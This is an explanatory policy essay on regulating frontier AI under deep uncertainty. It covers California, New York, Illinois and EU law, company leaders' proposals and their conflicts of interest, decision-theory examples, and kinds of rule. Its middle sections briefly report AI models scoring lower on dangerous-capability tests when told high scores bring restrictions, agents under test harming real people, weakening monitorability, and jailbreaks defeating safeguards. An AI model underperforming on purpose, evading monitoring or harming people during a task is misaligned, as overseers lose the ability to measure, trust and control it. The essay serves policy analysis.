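# Regulating frontier AI under deep uncertainty: conflicts of interest in proposals by AI company leaders

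## Frontier AI, the rules now in force and the companies proposing new ones

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. The American companies most relevant here are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. The European Union passed a law covering such models in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois followed in 2025 and 2026. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several of these companies asked for limits on their own industry, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of a federal law.

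### What the terms mean

A developer is the company that trains a model. Training is a very large computation that adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and change it.

Legislators have no agreed way to measure capability, so they mostly measure the computation used to train a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. Most of the Act's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. California and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

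A developer releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, usually through an app or a paid connection to its computers (an API). In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. It cannot recall the weights, and users can remove the model's safeguards with further training. Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff and systems use a model, before a release or without one.

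A model can matter a good deal while it is deployed only inside the company that developed it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. A rule that applied only on release would not have covered those models. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

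### The harms

People who want stricter rules mostly worry about four harms. A model could find flaws in software and exploit them, for a criminal or on its own, faster than defenders can repair them. It could give someone with little training the expert help needed to make a biological weapon. Its developer could lose control of it, so that it acts against instructions and evades the people and programs monitoring it. And it could speed up AI research. If each model does much of the work of building the next, capabilities may grow faster than anyone can test them, which would make the other harms harder to prevent.

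New York and Illinois wrote three of these into law. Both states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The list doesn't include faster AI research, which companies are openly pursuing. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* puts an automated AI researcher under the first of the company's three main goals. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models have gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing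 most of the code at major AI companies. The two state laws come closest to addressing this harm by requiring large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send the state a summary, normally every three months.

### The laws on the books

California became the first state to enact a frontier AI law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, traces key parts of the law to an expert working group's report. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The rewritten version follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The EU's AI Act is far broader than any of these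 laws, and only its chapter on general-purpose models appears below.

California's revenue threshold comes from the definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the reporting deadline from the National Law Review, and the fine from Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). The Illinois duties come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the fines from the Springfield Business Journal's reporting. The EU entries follow Articles 51 to 55, 101 and 113 of the AI Act.

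| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in the gravest cases; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
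| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Framework and model reports, as in California; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement with the state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315, with disclosure statements from 1 January 2027 and frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds as California | The New York duties, plus a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protection | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
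| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models; duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; heavier duties, as a rule, above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; with the heavier duties, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

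A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. In New York and Illinois, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

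The three state laws leave most of the substance to the companies. A large developer decides what capabilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do about them, publishes the result, and faces a fine if it departs from its own document. New York's legislature acknowledged in its findings that this approach came from the major developers, crediting them with voluntarily making such frameworks an industry best practice and complaining only that not all of them disclose enough. Only Illinois also requires an outside check, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that bill, the Daily Herald reported, and it passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against.

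The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as "large". For a developer with $5 billion in revenue it is 0.02%, while the EU could fine the same company up to $150 million. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and New York's Act gives private citizens no new right to sue. If the state laws change behaviour, it will probably be through the disclosures they require.

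Bills in Congress would set different thresholds. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes one that keeps the 10²⁶ figure but classifies developers by spending as well as revenue. A developer would count as "large" with only $50 million in revenue if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A start-up that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on its models is exempt from the heavier duties in all three states but would be subject to those in the federal bill. Companies near a threshold therefore have an interest in where it is set, because it can determine which competitors face the heavier duties.

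### 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, leaders of three frontier developers spoke in favour of limits within hours of one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a five-part federal law, including outside testing and a speed limit on AI-built AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. In an interview the same week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

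The statements differ more than VandeHei and Allen suggest by treating them as one plea. Amodei wants Congress to bind every developer, since only a law can make compliance universal. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on limits. Hassabis backed a principle and offered to work with governments, which commits Google to very little. Only Amodei's essay outlines a statute.

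Much the same had happened in September. On the 12th, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow capability growth so that safety work could keep up. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general idea. According to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and the Speaker of the House largely deferred to the White House. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. By the end of November there was still no new federal law.

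David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, responded to the November essay by calling the plan "regulatory capture", which means regulation that serves the regulated industry instead of the public, in either its design or its enforcement. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but small companies making custom models cannot. Amodei had expected this kind of criticism, and the September essay mentions that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation had already drawn the same accusation.

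Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, that Sacks favours holding AI companies accountable through product liability, under which a maker pays for the harm its product does, rather than through government approval. Sacks also thinks the danger is overstated, and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that "this is becoming a panic". How serious the danger is and whether a rule favours large companies are separate questions, since such a rule can still be worth having if the danger is real, and even a rule that favours nobody is a waste if the danger is slight.

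Some people who want more regulation are also suspicious of Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but argues that the industry should not police it, least of all through the company that is currently winning.

### What each of them has at stake

Every company in this debate, on either side of it, has money riding on the answer.

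- Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, has had two profitable quarters in a row, and promotes a total addressable market (everything customers might conceivably spend) of $30 trillion, by Karpf's account. Rules that slow its rivals would protect its lead, and a long delay to its next model could hurt the share sale.
- OpenAI, which Karpf thinks Anthropic is beating at its own game, would gain from a shared limit that kept the leader from pulling away, and would lose whatever it could have earned above that limit.
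- Google can pay for compliance out of its advertising and cloud businesses, and it has invested in Anthropic, so it can profit from a rival's success as well as its own.
- Meta also lives on advertising, and for years it published the weights of its Llama models; a rule that made developers answerable for what others do with downloaded weights would count against that strategy.
- xAI would gain time to catch up if a rule slowed only the leaders, and would lose its chance if a rule froze every company in its present place.
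- Nvidia sells the chips on which many developers train and run their models, so slower growth in training means fewer sales, whichever developer is ahead.
- Venture investors own pieces of many small companies, which fixed costs would hurt most, though some also hold shares in the large labs; Sacks co-founded one venture firm, Craft Ventures.

None of this settles whether anyone's argument is right. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company is in an awkward position, because it can pull others towards better practices but also accelerates the whole field by being ahead. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which an outsider would have trouble checking. Anthropic recently postponed releases and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, and hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether that was a sacrifice. Many employees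 at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Legislators cannot examine those models themselves, so they have to decide how to treat proposals from the companies that know the most about the models and have the most to gain from the rules.

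## What it means that no one knows what a good rule would be

Nobody knows what a good rule for frontier AI would be. Experts who have read the same evidence disagree about what could go wrong, how likely it is, and how much delay or expense would be worth accepting to prevent it. It therefore matters who proposes a rule, because legislators can't check Amodei's outline against a known right answer and strike out whatever helps Anthropic but harms the public.

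### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A fire insurer faces risk because it cannot tell which houses will burn next year but knows from decades of claims roughly how many will. Someone faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty when they can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for giving them probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote in 2003 about a harder case, deep uncertainty, with century-long problems in mind. The term now means a situation in which experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them.

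Experts on frontier AI disagree about which outcomes are possible, how likely they are, and how to weigh them against each other. Some don't consider loss of control a real possibility, and those who do give very different odds. No amount of data could settle how long a society should wait for new medicines in exchange for a lower chance of catastrophe.

Some statisticians reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, because anyone can name the odds at which they would bet, and AI experts often do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI without past data to calibrate the estimate. That probably goes too far, since a forecaster with a good record on other questions deserves some attention.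 But a regulator can't check odds on AI the way an insurer checks its estimates against the next year's fires, so it has no comparable way to find out whose odds to use.

### Four unknowns

The most obvious unknown is how likely the harms are. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting world events) and members of the public. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 10% chance that by 2100 an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and a 2% chance if progress is slow. The median expert gives a 62% chance of a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. Aـseparate survey of 272 experts, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, is more alarming. Its respondents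 judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 on current trends. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. They surely overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but nobody can say by how much.

Median forecasts also don't show how much experts disagree. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes some experts who find human extinction through loss of control plausible and others who think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty for the other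 half, so a wide range of outcomes would remain even if the experts agreed.

Regulators would like to test before release how dangerous a model is, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which a model's test scores do not reliably predict what it will do in use. In one experiment, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Models can also often detect when someone is testing them, and in some experiments they scored lower on tests of dangerous capabilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

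Measurement may be getting harder, too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Testing can also do harm. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It has since tightened its controls and resumed most of the work. These problems matter for Amodei's preferred model, the US aviation regulator. Aviation regulators can hold aircraft to numerical reliability standards, but Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified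 assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

It is also unclear which safeguards work, though they are improving. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. One generation of models later, they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long, but they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. These results show that effort can improve safeguards, but not how much protection a few more hours provide against a determined group with months to spare.

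The effects of a rule are the least understood of all. Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess the effects of the EU and California requirements in detail, and the main duties in New York and Illinois have still not taken effect. Some rules could have the opposite of their intended effect. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because the documents may later be used against them in court. A law that punished developers for dangers they knew about, without requiring them to keep records, might leave everyone knowing less about those dangers. Developers can also now improve a model's results by using more computation when it answers. A threshold based on training computation would miss those gains and might encourage developers to seek them.

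### A decision table

A small example shows how much these unknowns matter. Suppose a regulator does not know whether the hazard is high or low, and must choose among no rule, a strict limit on capabilities, and a staged rule that tightens as evidence of danger comes in. The losses are made-up numbers in arbitrary units, and they include both the harm from AI and the cost of the rule.

| Choice | Loss if the hazard is high | Loss if the hazard is low | Largest possible loss | Largest possible regret |
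|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Strict limit | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Staged rule | 40 | 8 | 40 | 20 |

A regulator who wants the smallest worst-case loss picks the strict limit, because its loss is never more than 30. Economists call this the minimax rule.

Regret is how much more a regulator loses than it would have lost with the best choice in the same circumstances. If the hazard is high, the strict limit is best, with a loss of 20, so the regret is 80 for having no rule and 20 for the staged rule. If the hazard is low, having no rule is best, with no loss, so the regret is 30 for the strict limit and 8 for the staged rule. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, a method called minimax regret. By that standard, the staged rule is best, because its largest regret is 20, compared with 30 for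 the strict limit and 80 for no rule.

Neither method needs a probability, which makes both attractive under deep uncertainty, but someone can change the answer minimax regret gives just by getting an extreme option onto the agenda. Suppose the table also included a total ban, with a loss of 0 if the hazard is high and 90 if it is low. The ban's largest regret is 90, so no one using this method would choose it. But including it lowers the best achievable loss under a high hazard from 20 to 0. This raises the staged rule's largest regret to 40 and leaves the strict limit's at 30, so the strict limit now wins.

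Most cost-benefit analysis uses expected loss instead, which weights each loss by its probability. Write *p* for the probability that the hazard is high:

- no rule: 100*p*
- strict limit: 20*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 10*p*
- staged rule: 40*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 + 32*p*

Having no rule gives the smallest loss when *p* is below about 0.12, the point where 100*p* equals 8 + 32*p*. The strict limit gives the smallest loss when *p* is above about 0.52, the point where 30 − 10*p* equals 8 + 32*p*. The staged rule gives the smallest loss between those values.

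At *p* = 0.3, the expected losses are 30 with no rule, 27 with the strict limit and 17.6 with the staged rule. Suppose the regulator could learn whether the hazard is high before choosing. It would pick the strict limit if the hazard is high, losing 20, and no rule otherwise, losing nothing. Its expected loss would then be 0.3 × 20 = 6. The difference between this and the staged rule's expected loss, 17.6 − 6 = 11.6, is the value of perfect information, which is the largest loss the regulator should accept to resolve the question.

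Real tests are worth much less than perfect knowledge of the hazard. If a test gave the right answer 80% of the time, whatever the true hazard is, the regulator would choose the strict limit after an alarm and no rule otherwise. The expected loss would be 15, so the test would be worth only 2.6. A fairly modest error rate thus removes most of the value of knowing the hazard, which is one reason the evaluation gap matters so much.

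If a regulator minimizes expected loss, whoever supplies the probability largely chooses the rule. Raising the estimate from 0.10 to 0.15 changes the best choice from no rule to a staged rule, and no regulator has evidence good enough to tell those two numbers apart. The choice also depends on how the hazard is defined. Using the Forecasting Research Institute's 10% for a global catastrophe, the regulator would choose no rule, but using its 62% for a smaller disaster, the regulator would choose the strict limit. A careful analyst would change the losses along with the definition, since the death of a tenth of humanity is far worse than 100 on a scale designed for smaller accidents. But someone has to supply the losses too. If an adviser persuades the regulator that the loss from an unnecessary strict limit would be 15 instead of 30, the strict limit becomes the best choice at any probability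 above about 0.26, including 0.3.

Companies hold much of the information behind all these numbers, and they may slant it in their own favour. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated parties gain control of decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that sound governance cannot depend on a single forecast of AI progress to 2030. In the example, that would mean favouring a rule that does tolerably well across a range of probabilities, as the staged rule does. But that result depends on the losses in the table, which a proposer could also have chosen.

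### Acting early and waiting

The table describes a single choice, but a regulator can also choose when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but cannot yet see what needs changing. By the time they can, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

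Bengio and colleagues describe a version specific to AI, the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on thin evidence may entrench rules that do not work or do harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The speed of the field makes this dilemma worse. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they had to publish an early update to the first edition of their report. The second edition, in February 2026, reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. On 8 May the evaluation group METR published a result for an Anthropic model that succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of just over three hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that its median expert had expected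 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The survey was still open when METR published.

Economists have described precisely when waiting is worthwhile. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness whose value was uncertain. Development is permanent, while a preserved wilderness can still be developed later. If better information will arrive, preservation has an extra value, called the option value of delay, because it lets the owner use that information. This value exists even for someone who does not mind risk. Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who treat the average of the possible outcomes as certain will choose the irreversible option too often.

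For example, suppose *p* is 0.3 in the table and the regulator can either pass the staged rule permanently now or leave the industry alone for a year and then learn for certain whether the hazard is high. Acting now has an expected loss of 17.6, compared with 6 for waiting, plus 0.3 times whatever extra harm the unregulated year does if the hazard is high. Waiting is better as long as that extra harm stays below about 39. If the year provides only the 80% test instead of certainty, the limit falls to about 9. If legislators could replace the staged rule as soon as they learned more, waiting would lose most of its advantage, because acting now would preserve the same option.

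Option value favours whichever choice is easier to undo, and people disagree about which one that is. A law can outlast the reasons for it because companies build their compliance around it, officials build careers on it, and other states copy it, as New York and Illinois copied California's thresholds. But a law can also be easier to change than its opponents fear, at least while it is new. New York rewrote its RAISE Act within about three months of the governor's first signature, before any company had to comply.

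Waiting also closes off options. A developer cannot take back published weights, and a government that lets AI speed up AI research may have less time for every later decision. Both the optimists and the pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act. That disagreement matters because waiting is fairly safe if a warning is likely, but a regulator cannot count on learning from experience if the first serious failure could also be the worst.

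Amodei has used this reasoning to argue first for delaying binding rules and now for adopting them. By his account, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and an early law would probably have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed measures that kept options open, such as disclosure laws and export controls on chips. He now thinks that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at exploiting software flaws, has settled the question and that binding rules should follow. That is a reasonable reading for cybersecurity, but his proposal also covers biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Congress would still be acting on a forecast in those areas, since he writes only that biological risks may soon follow and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind.

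### The precautionary case

People who want rules before there is proof of harm usually rely on some form of the precautionary principle. The best-known version comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The argument for applying the principle to frontier AI has four premises, each open to objection.

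1. *Frontier AI could do grave harm that nobody can undo.* Sceptics answer that the worst scenarios require capabilities AI may never have, or failures that monitoring would catch. This is a better objection to extinction scenarios than to cyberattacks or help with biological weapons.
2. *Nobody can show that the chance is negligible.* The same is true of countless imaginary disasters, so the premise needs some positive reason for concern. Expert forecasts of several per cent provide one, for those who trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not.
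3. *When a possible harm is grave and irreversible, uncertainty is no reason to delay protection.* The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection is that rules can do grave harm too. A limit that delays a cure costs lives, and the patients who die do not get a second chance. Applied consistently, a strict precautionary principle forbids both the rule and its absence.
4. *Some available rule would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.* Under deep uncertainty this is exactly what no one has established.

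Sunstein's objection defeats any version of the precautionary principle that forbids whatever might be dangerous. It does not defeat the Rio version, which asks only for cost-effective measures and holds only that missing proof is not a sufficient reason to do nothing. But the Rio version does not establish which rule Congress should pass, so a company that appeals to precaution still has to defend its own draft.

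### The case for waiting for evidence

The opposing case is that rules are costly and hard to withdraw, that the evidence for the gravest harms is thin, and that better evidence will come before much irreparable harm is done. Casper and colleagues collect several statements of this view. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, writing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only once people understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

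The claim that rules are costly is weaker for some rules than for others. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing a rule about what developers may build. But they argue that it is a reason not to postpone rules about how developers work, such as registering models or reporting incidents, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They call the downside of registration practically negligible compared with the risks, but they assert this without measuring it. Sacks's complaint about fixed costs for small companies is a fair challenge to that assertion when a rule applies to small companies.

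Companies partly control how thin the evidence is. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues note that the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke up on its tenth. Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests spent years demanding more research before governments acted. These precedents are good reasons to ask who benefits from delay, but they do not show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto, with an expert group's report to draw on.

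The premise that better evidence will come has a mixed record. Such evidence did come for cybersecurity in 2026, as Amodei points out, but AISI's results suggest that AI agents are becoming harder to monitor. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats uncertainty as a permanent feature of complex systems that research will not remove. If that is right, a regulator who waits for certainty will never act. The last premise is that little irreparable harm will happen in the meantime. It depends on the warning events that the forecasters disagree about, and it is the weakest of the four premises for any model whose weights are about to become public.

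The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, demands a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, which leaves room for most of the reporting duties that Casper and colleagues want. The remaining dispute is mainly about binding limits, such as caps on capability or powers to block a release. People on both sides of that dispute have private stakes. Casado's firm invests in AI companies, and Casper and colleagues point out that five of the article's seventeen authors, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta, had business affiliations that the article did not list.

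## Kinds of rule and what each requires a regulator to know

Legislators who cannot tell which rule is right still have to choose what kind of rule to write. They can tell a company what to do, set a result for it to achieve, make it write and follow its own plan, or make it pay for damage afterwards. These kinds of rule differ in whose knowledge they depend on and in what happens if that knowledge is wrong.

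### Actions, results and plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by whether the government steps in at the planning, acting or output stage of a company's work.

A prescriptive rule orders or forbids particular actions at the acting stage. To write one, the regulator has to know which actions make a product safe. Those actions also have to be much the same for every company and stay so for years, so prescriptive rules suit stable industries whose members work in similar ways. Companies usually know more than officials about which precautions work, but they have little reason to volunteer the expensive ones. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes a very simple prescriptive rule in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development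 of superintelligence. The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. By about mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10²⁵. If MIRI has set the limit too low, the treaty would forbid a great deal of harmless work, and if training methods improve enough, someone could build a dangerous model without exceeding it.

A performance standard sets a required result and leaves the method to the company. A workplace regulator, for example, can limit workers' exposure to a chemical without saying how a factory must achieve that. The regulator has to know what level is safe and be able to measure it cheaply, and measurement is the harder requirement for frontier AI. Suppose a standard allowed a model to give dangerous help with a pathogen in at most one of every 10,000 attempts to extract it. To be 95% confident that a model met the standard, testers would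 need to make about 30,000 attempts and have none succeed. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of attack they had tried, and a model that passed could still give dangerous help to someone who found a new jailbreak the next day.

Management-based regulation requires a company to identify its own hazards and plan for them. American meat inspectors used to rely on sight and smell, which do not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to list the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it could control them, set a limit at each point, and keep records. The plant chooses the limits and methods, and government inspectors can examine the records and take their own samples. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for this form is strongest where companies differ from one another and officials cannot easily measure results. Both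 conditions hold for frontier AI, and California, New York and Illinois regulate it this way by requiring safety frameworks.

The regulator still has to recognise a bad plan. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) says that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and that there is no realistic way to make the company say more under that law. A developer that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise little, and it can also change what it has promised. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

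Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the company doesn't have to carry it out. Companies therefore risk less by being candid, but they can also ignore the plan more easily. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can bring real improvements, but probably not large or reliable enough ones to be the main form of environmental protection. Legislators should probably expect no more from AI companies' safety frameworks, because the risks of AI are harder to measure than a factory's emissions.

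### Standards and liability

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) explains the difference as one of timing. The content of a rule is set before people act, whereas the content of a standard is set afterwards, as when a court decides after a crash what speed was reasonable. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to interpret and apply, so rules tend to be cheaper where the same situation comes up often.

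Suppose, for illustration, that a sound rule on testing takes $20 million of research to write, and that a developer then spends $200,000 per release to apply it. Under a standard, each developer instead spends $2 million per release working out what testing would be reasonable. The rule saves $1.8 million per release, so it pays for itself by the twelfth. If it stays sound for 30 releases, it costs $26 million in total, compared with $60 million for the standard. If new training methods make it obsolete after ten releases, it costs $22 million, compared with $20 million for the standard. Frontier AI is therefore close to the worst case for detailed rules, because only a few companies release models and the models change from year to year.

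California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, contained a standard that would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and would have let the attorney general seek damages if they failed (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). The legislature did not need to know in 2024 what reasonable care would involve in 2028, but a court would have had to find out, largely from the defendant's own records and from experts who had worked in the industry. Courts often treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, so a few leading developers could have ended up defining the standard. A standard also gives little guidance until courts have decided cases, and a case about mass casualties would come only after people had been killed or injured.

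Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful, so the court needs to establish only the cause and the amount of the damage. The developer, which knows most about its own precautions, decides how many are worth taking. This is an advantage of the product liability that Sacks prefers to government approval.

Liability works only if the company can pay. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and could remove the danger for $50 million a year. The expected harm to society is $100 million a year, so the precaution is worthwhile. But the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year, and it saves money by taking the risk. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone is sometimes too weak, particularly for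 problems such as pollution, where a victim may struggle to show whose emissions did the damage. Someone harmed by a cyberattack that a criminal carried out using downloaded model weights would have the same difficulty. Compulsory insurance would make more money available for compensation, but an insurer would have to price a risk with no claims history.

### Prior approval and disclosure

Under prior approval, a company may not act until an official agrees. Amodei proposed a version in June 2026. Models above a compute threshold would undergo outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises. The government could block a model if it judged the risks unacceptable, though Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to persuade a court before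 doing so.

Approval is the most demanding kind of rule for a regulator, who must judge each new model before anyone has seen it in general use. An official who approves a dangerous model will be blamed for it, but hardly anyone will learn what they missed if the official blocks a safe one, so agencies tend to err on the side of refusal. Amodei makes a similar complaint about the regulation of medicines in the same essay that recommends approval for AI. He writes that a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European system, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. He argues that the two cases differ because AI itself brings new dangers quickly, while the fields it speeds up have regulators built for a slower pace. He may be right, but an AI agency could develop the same habits.

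Disclosure duties require the least knowledge from a regulator, because legislators need to know only which questions to ask and the company supplies the answers. Coglianese and Lazer regard disclosure as a basic form of management-based regulation when it is meant to make managers pay attention to a danger, because a company has to gather information before it can report it. Incident reports under California's SB 53 are an example. Disclosure fails if legislators ask about the wrong danger or if companies answer in generalities.

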